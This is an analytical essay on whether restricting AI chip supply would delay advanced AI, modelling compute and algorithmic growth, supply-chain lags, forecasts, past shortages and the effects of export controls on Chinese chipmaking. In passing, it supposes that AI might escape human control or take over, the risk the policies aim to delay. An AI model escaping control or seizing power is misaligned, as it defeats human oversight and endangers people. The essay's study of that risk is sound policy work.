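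Progress that comes from better data spreads less freely, however. A new algorithm may fit in a short paper, but a large library of practice tasks for training models is expensive to build and easy to keep secret. Developers also use existing models to write training text, and running those models takes chips.

Scale and data probably each explain a large part of past gains. A freeze on compute would end the gains from scale, but gains from data could continue for some time.

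### Does algorithm research need chips?

Developers use most of their research compute on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute for the final training of the models it released, and the rest for experiments. When compute for experiments stops growing, the effect on research depends on whether researchers can take its place.

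Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can readily replace the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Suppose a company doubles both its researchers and its compute every year. Its research effort doubles too, and after five years it is 32 times as large. Now suppose a freeze holds compute at 1 while the number of researchers still grows to 32. If they are substitutes, the effort might follow this formula:

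research effort = ((√compute + √researchers) ÷ 2)²

This gives about 11. Research has slowed, but the extra people make up for much of the missing compute. If they are complements, it might instead follow this one:

research effort = 2 ÷ (1/compute + 1/researchers)

This gives only 1.9, and no number of extra researchers could raise it above 2. They would spend their time waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which case is closer to the truth. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all, and looked at how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage change in compute per employee when relative prices change by 1 per cent. Values above 1 mean substitutes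 and values below 1 mean complements. (The two formulas above correspond to 2 and 0.5.)

Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, which means that the two are strong substitutes. When they instead counted experiments close in size to a company's largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because raw compute became cheaper relative to salaries, while experiments near the frontier became more expensive as models grew.

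Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. OpenAI's 90 per cent share for experiments in 2024 suggests a very different ratio. A wrong but constant ratio would not affect the estimates, but one that changed over time would, especially the figure for frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive. A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves the question for later research.

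Even if algorithmic progress depends heavily on experiments near the size of the largest models, a freeze would not necessarily slow it. If the largest models stopped growing, experiments near their size would stop needing more computing power, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could run as many as before. A freeze would slow research more if progress requires ever larger experiments, and there are signs that it does. A researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Some ideas may also work only at large scale. Teaching GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, so nobody could have shown the method's value on a model that small.

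A rough calculation gives a sense of the possible slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues find that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so in their model a lasting slowdown in research effort eventually slows algorithms by as much. Suppose that salaries make up a third of research spending and compute two-thirds, in line with an estimate they cite, and that the two inputs are halfway between substitutes and complements (an elasticity of 1). Suppose also that the number of researchers keeps tripling. These are the resulting yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency:

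| Policy | Growth in research compute | Eventual gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Chip speed frozen | 2.1-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Number of chips in use frozen | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| All compute frozen | none | 1.4-fold |

These figures could be much too high or much too low, because nobody outside the companies knows the spending shares. They also don't account for gains that would be lost because they appear only at scale.

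### What if AI does the research?

A company that can't hire three times as many researchers every year might use AI systems instead. AI already helps with research at the leading companies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These systems also need chips, so they would compete with experiments for a fixed supply. But a better algorithm can let the same chips run more AI researchers, which could then find even better algorithms.

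Whether better algorithms would overcome a freeze depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in compute or staff if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual effect since early 2025 at no more than about 9 per cent per point. That figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive, over a period when the models gained 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The engineers probably overestimated, but the effect per point seems to be rising, so the threshold might not be far away.

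Diminishing returns could still limit software progress. The evaluation group METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than it did for people. If compute and researchers are strong complements, meaning that more of one can't easily replace the other, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would soon run short of compute for experiments. Ho thinks such limits make a runaway improvement in software less likely than it once seemed, but not impossible.

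This is the main reason to doubt that a freeze on chips would keep slowing algorithmic progress for long. A freeze would work best if it began before AI could do most of the research.

### Could someone find a method that needs little compute?

All these estimates assume that AI keeps improving in roughly the ways it has so far. A new kind of algorithm might instead give AI dangerous abilities with a modest number of chips, and then limits on chip production would do little to delay them.

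In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down by controlling large computing clusters and requiring companies to publish their research. Critics repeatedly objected that scientists who could still share ideas freely might discover and publish a far more efficient way for machines to learn. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes had argued a year earlier that the real work towards human-level AI consists of people experimenting with tiny models and posting the results online. He expects that once they succeed, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superhuman system from scratch.

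Defenders of the plan replied that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and the plan would not greatly increase the effort going into them. Some cited the finding that nearly 90 per cent of past algorithmic progress depended on scale. They also argued that companies would have less reason to look for new methods if they had to share them. Critics answered that researchers had given away most of the ideas behind modern AI, including the transformer, so they might keep looking for new methods even without a profit.

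The defenders have the stronger case that a breakthrough is unlikely in any given year, but a halt might have to last for decades, and the transformer shows how much a single idea can reduce the compute needed. Another 77-fold improvement would cut the compute for a model like DeepSeek-R1 from about 4 × 10^24 operations to 5 × 10^22. Sixteen H100s, the limit for unmonitored chips in MIRI's proposed agreement, could perform that many operations in about three months. DeepSeek-R1 is far behind today's best models, so one such discovery would probably not be enough to let anyone train a dangerous system, but two or three might be.

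Limits on chip quality would offer some protection against this, which is why PauseAI wants them. A cap on the number of new AI accelerators would offer much less, because the method would need only a few existing chips.

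## How long a delay would a slowdown buy?

Freezing chip quality would probably delay advanced AI by months, while stopping all growth in compute could delay it by years or even decades. Both estimates assume that the policy takes effect immediately. But restrictions on lithography and new fabs would take several years to affect AI developers, and some forecasters expect very capable AI sooner than that.

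### A simple formula

Suppose some AI ability needs a thousand times as much effective compute as today's best models have. That is three orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the ability is three years away. In general:

wait in years = D ÷ g

Here D is the distance to the ability in orders of magnitude, and g is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year. Effective compute is a product, so its growth in orders of magnitude is a sum:

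g = price-performance + quantity of chips + algorithms

For example, training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. Better hardware price-performance accounts for about 0.16 orders of magnitude and higher spending for the other 0.54. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it adds another 0.48, for a total of 1.18 a year. At that rate, an ability five years away requires 5.9 orders of magnitude more effective compute.

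If price-performance stopped improving, g would fall to 1.02 and the wait would rise to about 5.8 years (5.9 ÷ 1.02), a delay of nine months. If all growth in compute stopped, only algorithms would still improve, and the wait would be about 12 years (5.9 ÷ 0.48). If the quantity of chips stopped growing but chips kept getting better, the wait would be a little over nine years. That last figure treats longer training runs as extra chips, which seems fair now that runs can't get much longer.

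Nobody knows D for any dangerous ability, but the formula is still useful for comparing policies, because a given policy lengthens every wait by the same proportion. A freeze on price-performance adds 15 per cent to the wait, and a complete stop makes it about two and a half times as long. The delay in years therefore depends heavily on how far away the ability was. If it was two years away, freezing price-performance would delay it by less than four months.

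A complete stop is also more drastic than a cap on production. AI 2027 projected in April 2025 that the world would produce chips equivalent to 25 million H100s in 2026, bringing the installed stock to 40 million. If governments held production at that level and no chips wore out, the stock would still grow by 63 per cent in the first year, 38 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the third. If the largest training runs kept using the same share of the stock, a five-year wait would become about ten and a half years. In theory, a cap on output could achieve most of what a complete stop would.

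Growth in AI chip production may slow without any policy, which would leave less growth for a cap to prevent. AI 2027 forecast that the number of AI chips made each year would grow 1.65-fold annually until 2027. Growth would then slow to about 1.25-fold because AI would have used up the spare capacity in existing fabs.

### If algorithms slow down too

A compute freeze would probably slow algorithms as well. The slower rates of algorithmic progress estimated earlier for each kind of freeze give these waits in years, calculated from unrounded rates:

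| Policy | 5-year wait, algorithms unaffected | 5-year wait, algorithms slowed | 2-year wait, algorithms unaffected | 2-year wait, algorithms slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance frozen | 5.8 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Quantity of chips frozen | 9.3 | 14 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| All compute growth stopped | 12 | 37 | 4.9 | 15 |

Whether algorithmic progress also slows hardly affects the delay from a freeze on chip quality, but it changes the delay from a complete stop by a factor of three. The estimates that assume slower algorithmic progress are probably too high when the wait is short, because research would not slow immediately. Developers would keep finding improvements with their existing chips, and the pace would drop only as the easier ideas ran out.

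*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* contains the most careful published model of how long a slowdown would delay advanced AI. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Its two main assumptions are that time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the model's assumptions, this implies that if compute grew half as fast, time horizon would too.

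Freezing price-performance would remove about 22 per cent of compute growth in the example above. By the paper's rule, a five-year wait would become 6.4 years, the same as in the table. Freezing the quantity of chips would make it about 22 years instead of 14, because the rule doesn't let extra researchers make up for missing chips. The paper also tries a version that counts researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would slow it by about 90 per cent, and a five-year wait would become 50 years.

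Under OpenAI's spending plans, compute grows more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder abilities are delayed longer because more of the time needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

A test of the model compared larger and smaller versions of two open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute at about the same rate in both, as the theory predicts, but the gains seemed to level off in the largest versions. If returns do diminish like this, delays would be longer, with AI that can do week-long tasks forecast to arrive seven years late instead of two.

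These forecasts could be badly wrong if AI takes over the research, a possibility the model excludes. The model's baseline is also out of date. It assumed that time horizons double every seven months, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That paper was written for METR, which devised the measure. Public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If their time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 167 hours, a working month, in about ten months, in the autumn of 2027.

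*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check these conclusions well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could be read in several ways.

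In the simple formula, doubling g halves both the wait and the delay. A freeze on price-performance that would delay advanced AI by nine months at the old pace would delay it by about four and a half at the doubled pace. If the whole speed-up came from algorithms, the delay would be even shorter, because chips would then account for a smaller share of progress.

### How soon would a restriction affect AI?

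A restriction on chipmaking affects AI only after it has passed through the supply chain. Engineers develop a lithography machine, a chipmaker installs it in a fab, the fab makes chips, and an AI developer puts them in a data centre and trains a model. At each stage, companies can keep using what earlier stages have already delivered.

The longest lags are at the start of this chain. EUV lithography took decades to develop. ASML delivered its first High-NA machine to Intel in late 2023, at least six years before TSMC plans to adopt the technology. Banning lithography research today would have little effect on the chips available this decade, because the machines that will make them already exist or are nearly finished.

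A fab usually takes two to four years to build, but can take longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began production there about five years later. Designing a chip takes a year and a half to two years, though designers can work while the fab is being built. Wafers then spend several months in production. Developers can build the data centre, which takes about two years, while they wait for the chips. Because many of these steps overlap, adding up their durations would overstate the total.

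David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, argued in 2025 that chip production policy mostly comes too late to matter if timelines are short, because decisions about fabs and power stations shape the next decade and would do little about an AI takeoff before 2028. If AI developed slowly, he argued, chips would go wherever people could use them most profitably, and the countries that made the best use of AI would gain more than those that made the chips. Manheim was writing about attempts to keep chips from China. His argument about short timelines applies fully to a policy that reduces the supply for everyone, but his argument about slow development has little bearing on it.

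Erich Grunewald, who researches chip controls, replied that the lag depends on what governments restrict. He estimated that a 2025 change in export policy on finished chips could begin to affect Chinese AI models in 2027, while a change in policy on chipmaking equipment would take until around 2030. Memory and chip design software probably fell in between. Grunewald also expected equipment controls to keep limiting China's compute well into the 2030s or even the 2040s, so a control that takes effect late can still have a large effect if advanced AI is slow to arrive.

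Manheim accepted the distinction but not all of its implications. Some of the people Grunewald cited expected AI to match the best human programmers around 2029, and a restriction that began to work in 2030 would come too late to delay that. Manheim ended up thinking that export controls on chips would probably matter but that policy on chip production still would not.

Grunewald's figures and the construction times above suggest roughly these lags for broad chip restraint:

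| What governments restrict | Approximate lag before it affects AI models |
|---|---|
| Research on new lithography | 10 years or more |
| Construction of new fabs | 4 to 6 years |
| Sale of chipmaking machines | about 5 years |
| Memory and chip design software | 2 to 5 years |
| Finished AI chips | up to 2 years |

A worldwide halt in production would probably take effect in less than the two years given in the last row. Chips are scarce, so developers install them soon after they are made and have few in reserve.

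Adding the lag to the simple model gives:

delay = (stretch − 1) × (original wait − lag)

The stretch is the factor by which the policy lengthens the remaining wait once it takes effect. If the lag is at least as long as the original wait, the policy causes no delay. Suppose governments ban the sale of better lithography machines, which eventually freezes price-performance and stretches the remaining wait by a factor of 1.15. With a five-year lag, the ban would not delay an ability that is five years away. It would delay one that is ten years away by nine months, or by nearly a year and a half if it also slows algorithms.

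Stopping the supply of finished chips works much better. If the policy takes two years to have an effect and an ability is five years away, a complete stop would delay the ability by more than four years, even if algorithms kept improving at the usual rate. But an ability two years away would still arrive before the policy had any effect.

### How much time is left?

In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally estimated a 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. He uses the term to mean roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. If he is right, none of the restrictions in the table would reliably delay it. Only an almost immediate halt in the supply of chips could make a difference, and even then developers would keep the chips they already had. But AI may reach this threshold well before it can escape human control, so a policy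 that takes longer to work could still affect the more dangerous stages.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several predictions and points out that they often concern different things. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2027 but doesn't define it. A Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and skilled forecasters gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, which it defined as AI that beats top experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks for at most five times the cost of a person.

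With that much time, restrictions on lithography machines look more useful. After a five-year lag, a freeze on price-performance would have 18 of the 23 years to work. It would delay advanced AI by about three years, or five if algorithmic progress also slowed. The estimate is very rough because it assumes today's growth rates will continue for that long, which nobody expects.

Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts, at least for the near future. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to doubt that a policy with a ten-year lag would take effect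 in time, although errors over 18 months don't show that forecasts for 2050 are wrong.

This uncertainty favours restricting output over restricting research, because output restrictions take effect sooner and remove more growth, so they help in more of the possible futures. Lithography restrictions are worth considering mainly in case advanced AI is a decade or more away, or another policy has already delayed it by that long.

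### Published guesses

Few people have estimated how long restricting chips in general would delay advanced AI, and most of the estimates are guesses in online discussions. The largest came from someone who had helped produce *AI 2040: Plan A*. This person proposed a variant of the plan that would rely on heavily restricting the supply of compute, and thought that in many possible futures it would cause a delay of 15 to 30 years on its own, but did not include a calculation in the comment.

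In the default scenario that accompanies Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2030, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, so the wait without a slowdown is about four years. In the simple model, if compute stopped growing immediately and algorithmic progress were unaffected, the delay would be about six years. If algorithmic progress slowed as much as in the table above, the delay would be about 26 years. A delay of 15 to 30 years is therefore possible, but only if a shortage of chips holds back research severely and AI can't take over enough of the work to compensate. Hidden chips could also shorten the delay.

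Another commenter, discussing a different proposal, guessed that ending all processor production worldwide would make timelines 1.3 to 3 times as long, adding no more than a few years. The commenter reasoned that the chips already installed are probably enough for AI that far exceeds people in most respects, even if it still has odd weaknesses. In the simple model, a complete stop makes timelines 2.5 times as long if progress in algorithms is unaffected, which is within this range. The two commenters' guesses differ mainly over how much progress in algorithms would slow, and neither commenter gave evidence on that.

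Researchers have modelled some milder policies in more detail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the AI Futures Project's model this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true delay was slightly longer. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company loses little of what drives its progress.

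Amodei also proposed making developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that superintelligence would be delayed by about four months. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

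A larger cut in research compute would cause a longer delay. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies devote no more than 15 per cent of their compute to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in which AI improves itself) by a year. In their example, a company starts at 64 per cent, so the cap cuts its research compute to just under a quarter of what it was. At recent growth rates, a company would need about a year to make up the loss, which makes their estimate plausible.

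A limit on how companies use their chips can work as soon as they comply, but it causes a one-off loss that later growth makes up for. Stopping the growth takes longer to have an effect, but the effect builds for as long as the policy lasts. Larsen and Dean would use their year to negotiate something more durable, because they think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, while Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce it. In the five-year example, a freeze on chip quality gives a shorter delay than even that, unless it also slows algorithms.

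## What happened when chip supply was disrupted or restricted before?

Accidents that cut the supply of computer parts have raised prices for a few months or years, after which they started falling again. Restrictions on China have lasted longer and have left its chip industry years behind, yet its AI models trail the best American ones by only months. None of these cases closely matches broad chip restraint, because the accidents were brief and the restrictions on China left every other country free to carry on.

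### The Thai floods of 2011

Hard drives store data on magnetic disks rather than chips, but they had a similar history. A few large factories made most of them, and their price per gigabyte had been falling for decades. In October 2011, floods in Thailand damaged factories that helped produce nearly half of the world's drives, according to Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives*. Within two weeks, the online backup company, which buys drives in bulk, saw the price of one three-terabyte drive rise from $129 to $349.

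The cost of a gigabyte of storage had dropped from over $1 million in 1981 to less than five cents in 2011, or about 43 per cent a year. In September 2011 Backblaze paid 4.4 cents. Its average cost then rose as high as 6.4 cents and did not return to 4.4 cents until September 2013. To keep the average down, the company switched brands, bought external drives and removed their cases, and asked friends and customers to buy drives in shops for it. It still spent $2.31 million over the two years, about 30 per cent more than the $1.78 million it would have spent if prices had followed the old trend. Buying the same drives as before would have cost $2.92 million. The floods didn't cause every increase, because late in 2012 Backblaze also moved to larger drives that at first cost more per gigabyte.

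Output recovered much sooner than prices. SupplyChainBrain reported that the research firm IHS forecast shipments of 524 million drives in 2012, 4.3 per cent more than in 2011, but did not expect prices to fall to their old level until 2014.

Once prices started falling again, they fell more slowly than before. This table combines Backblaze's figures from several years, including those in Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*:

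| Period | Total fall in cost per gigabyte | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 to January 2011 | 45% | 26% |
| September 2011 to September 2013 | none | none |
| January 2015 to January 2017 | 26% | 14% |
| 2017 to November 2022 | 56% | about 15% |

The slower decline in costs eventually affected Backblaze far more than the price spike did. If costs had kept falling by 26 per cent a year, Backblaze would have paid about 2.4 cents in September 2013, but it probably didn't reach that price until 2018 or 2019. By November 2022 the old trend would have brought the cost down to about 0.15 cents, but Backblaze was paying 1.44 cents, more than nine times as much.

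Branwen used the floods as a test case in *Slowing Moore's Law* and concluded that they had set hard drives back by two years. Backblaze's records support that figure. But the essay assumes that the price per gigabyte had been halving every year, which is much too fast for the period just before the floods, so it exaggerates how far drives fell behind afterwards. In August 2012 a dollar bought 20 gigabytes. Branwen predicted that it would buy 79 two years later, but it bought 33. At Backblaze's pre-flood rate, the prediction would have been about 37, so most of the shortfall came from the assumption.

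Branwen also looked for a burst of rapid progress that would bring prices back to the old trend, and found none. That conclusion holds up, because prices were still unusually high in August 2012 and had room to fall quickly, but fell by only about 22 per cent a year over the next two years.

### Did the floods cause the slower decline?

Mergers are one rival explanation. In 2011 and 2012 Seagate bought Samsung's hard drive business and Western Digital bought most of Hitachi's, which reduced the number of manufacturers from five to three. The companies had announced both deals by April 2011, months before the floods, so the floods did not cause them.

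With fewer competitors, the remaining companies may have found it easier to keep prices up. In a chapter of ERIA's *Vulnerability of Agricultural Production Networks and Global Food Value Chains* (2020), the economists Nakata, Sawada and Sekiguchi point out that shipments recovered quickly, but prices and profit margins at Seagate and Western Digital stayed above their earlier levels. The economists suggest that the floods led to an unspoken agreement to limit output, but they did not test this. Their prices are per drive, so they could have risen simply because customers were buying bigger drives. The higher margins are better evidence that competition had weakened.

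There is less evidence that the mergers slowed the technology. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019) compared the drive makers with flash storage makers. After the mergers, Seagate did better on all four of the study's measures, which included research spending and the cost of storage to users. Western Digital's results were mixed, possibly because China's competition authority had made it run the Hitachi business separately, with duplicate research and production. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) studied how the industry shrank from a dozen companies to three over 20 years. It found a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation, so losing a competitor does not always reduce innovation.

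Physical limits explain the slower decline better. David Rosenthal, an engineer who studies the cost of long-term storage, had predicted it before the floods. In *Dr. Pangloss and the Road-Maps* (2013), he wrote that about three-quarters of the fall in cost had come from packing more data into each square inch, and that the existing recording method was nearing its limit. Its replacement heats a tiny spot on the disk so that it can hold smaller bits. Seagate had planned for this to arrive in about 2009, but nobody was selling it by 2013. Both large manufacturers then expected density to grow by about 20 per cent a year, compared with 30 to 40 per cent historically. According to Rosenthal's *Storage Media Update* (2020), the new method had still made no impact on the mass market, and the bits on disks had not shrunk for about four years.

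Backblaze's figures also suggest that progress was slowing before the floods, since its costs fell by 26 per cent a year from 2009 to 2011, compared with a 30-year average of 43 per cent. The floods probably caused the price spike but had little to do with prices staying high afterwards. Losing a few months of output set buyers back about two years, while the stalled technology was still keeping prices up a decade later. A cap on chip output would have to stay in force to have a similarly lasting effect.

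### The resin fire of 1993

On 4 July 1993 an explosion shut a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Japan. The factory made about 60 per cent of the world's supply of a resin used in the plastic cases of memory chips. About two months later, the average price of memory on the spot market, where dealers sell chips for immediate delivery, had risen from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks. Large computer makers paid less because they had long-term contracts. These figures come from *Real Chip Shortage or Just a Panic*, a newspaper report from the time.

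Branwen says prices doubled immediately and stayed that high until Sumitomo repaired the plant more than four months later, but the doubling wasn't immediate if the spot price was still $39 about a month after the explosion. Sumitomo said it had several months of resin in stock, so panic buying probably caused much of the jump. The company restarted production before the end of the year, and the US industry's trade association said this would prevent a shortage, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*.

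Branwen also noticed that memory prices stayed flat from about 1993 to 1997 and suggested that the fire had lasting effects. The evidence for this is weak. PC Week's *DRAM Redux?* (1993) reported a memory shortage and rising prices six days before the explosion. New computers had about twice as much memory as a year earlier, and people were buying more of them. Memory was still scarce in March 1995, long after the factory reopened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Up Prices* (1995). In the same newspaper's *Kobe Quake Artificially Jolted Prices for Memory Chips, Analysts Speculate*, a memory dealer said that the fire had little effect on prices after several weeks.

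Smaller accidents can also cut output sharply for a short time. In December 2010, a voltage drop of about 0.07 seconds interrupted production at a Toshiba flash memory fab. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites an estimate that this reduced world output for the quarter by 7.5 per cent, although the fab was running fully again within two days. Such cases show how concentrated chip production is, but they are too brief to show the effects of a lasting restriction.

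### Slowdowns that nobody chose

Physical and engineering limits have also slowed chip technology. Until the mid-2000s, processors got faster largely because their clock rates (the number of steps they take each second) rose. Leading desktop processors went from about 33 million steps a second in 1990 to 3.8 billion in 2004, more than a hundredfold. Smaller transistors needed less voltage, so engineers could switch them faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. Then voltages got so low that transistors leaked current even when they were off, and engineers couldn't reduce the voltage much further. In 2004, Intel cancelled a planned Pentium 4 that would have run at 4 billion steps a second. Two decades later, the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 billion.

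Chipmakers hoped to use EUV lithography in the mid-2000s, but Samsung and TSMC did not begin mass production with it until 2018 and 2019. In the meantime, chipmakers printed the finest layers in several passes on older machines, as Chinese firms do now. Intel tried to use this method to pack transistors very tightly on its 10-nanometre node, but had so many defects that mass production slipped from about 2016 to 2019. Intel's delay barely affected Nvidia because TSMC made most of Nvidia's chips. Intel's competitors kept advancing while it was behind, which they could not do under a worldwide limit.

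AI sped up throughout this period. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 operations to train on two graphics processors made for video games. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23, or 600,000 times as many, on thousands of Nvidia V100s. Clock rates hardly changed in those eight years.

Developers could do this because neural networks suit parallel computing, in which many processors work at once. When a computer multiplies two grids of numbers, it can calculate one entry in the result without waiting for the others. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computer science, gives the most that extra processors can achieve:

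speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

Here n is the number of processors and p is the share of the work that they can split. If they can split 95 per cent of a program, a thousand processors run it only about 20 times as fast as one. If they can split 99.99 per cent, they run it about 900 times as fast. Many ordinary programs are closer to the first case, so they were hurt badly when clock rates stopped rising, while training a neural network can come close to the second.

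Each V100 could do at most about 80 times as many operations per second as one of AlexNet's processors, partly by using shorter numbers. On a logarithmic scale, that improvement accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute. Most of the rest came from higher spending, which paid for thousands of chips instead of two.

This history shows that AI can grow quickly when one kind of hardware progress stops. But it isn't a good test of a freeze on process nodes, because transistors kept shrinking the whole time. Designers built more parallel circuits with the extra transistors, which a freeze would also have taken away.

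The late arrival of EUV is more informative. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip in 2020, was made with a 7-nanometre TSMC process that did not use EUV. A ban on EUV machines in the 2010s would therefore not have stopped the A100.

Developers can't repeat the increase in spending, though. They were able to buy thousands of times as many chips because they started with two, which cost about $500 each. A thousand times what the five largest US technology companies plan to invest in 2026 would be several times the world's annual economic output. A freeze on chip quality would therefore be harder to overcome with money now than in 2012.

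### What the restrictions did to Chinese chips

The effort to hold back China is the closest thing to a deliberate test. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines there since 2019. In 2020 the United States cut off Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, from TSMC. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it added restrictions in 2023 and 2024, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts.

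US policy has since become less consistent. A rule published in January 2025 would have sorted countries into three tiers, but the new administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that in January 2026 the government began case-by-case review of sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which it had previously presumed it would refuse.

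Huawei is the clearest example of the effect of losing chip supply. In 2019 it designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and those were much worse than the competition, said Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on technology and national security, in a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, packaged two processors together and on paper came close to Nvidia's H100, then three years old. Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful.

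Huawei did not plan to release a better chip than the 910C until the end of 2027. By then, Nvidia planned to sell one 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. McGuire thinks the main reason is that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, is probably stuck at the 7-nanometre node. Huawei can still join more processors together or connect more chips, but both methods use more silicon, which SMIC struggles to supply.

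The gap in output is even larger. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and a press report implied about 300,000. Nvidia expected to make about 5 million, each five or six times as good. Multiplying quantity by quality gives Nvidia roughly 80 to 150 times as much new compute, which puts Huawei's output at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress's estimate for 2026 is similar, at 1 to 2 per cent.

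McGuire also calculated that if both companies made only their best chips, Huawei would need about 200 million of them to match Nvidia in 2027. On generous assumptions about defects, that would take 11 million silicon wafers a year, compared with TSMC's entire output of about 17 million. McGuire supports the controls, which may bias his judgement, but he based his comparison of the chips' quality on the companies' published plans. Nvidia's chief executive wanted permission to sell to China, so he had an incentive to exaggerate China's progress when he said it was only "nanoseconds behind".

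Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said in the autumn of 2026 that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) reported that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, were set to dominate sales there. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* says some analysts expect Chinese chips to take 90 per cent of the market.

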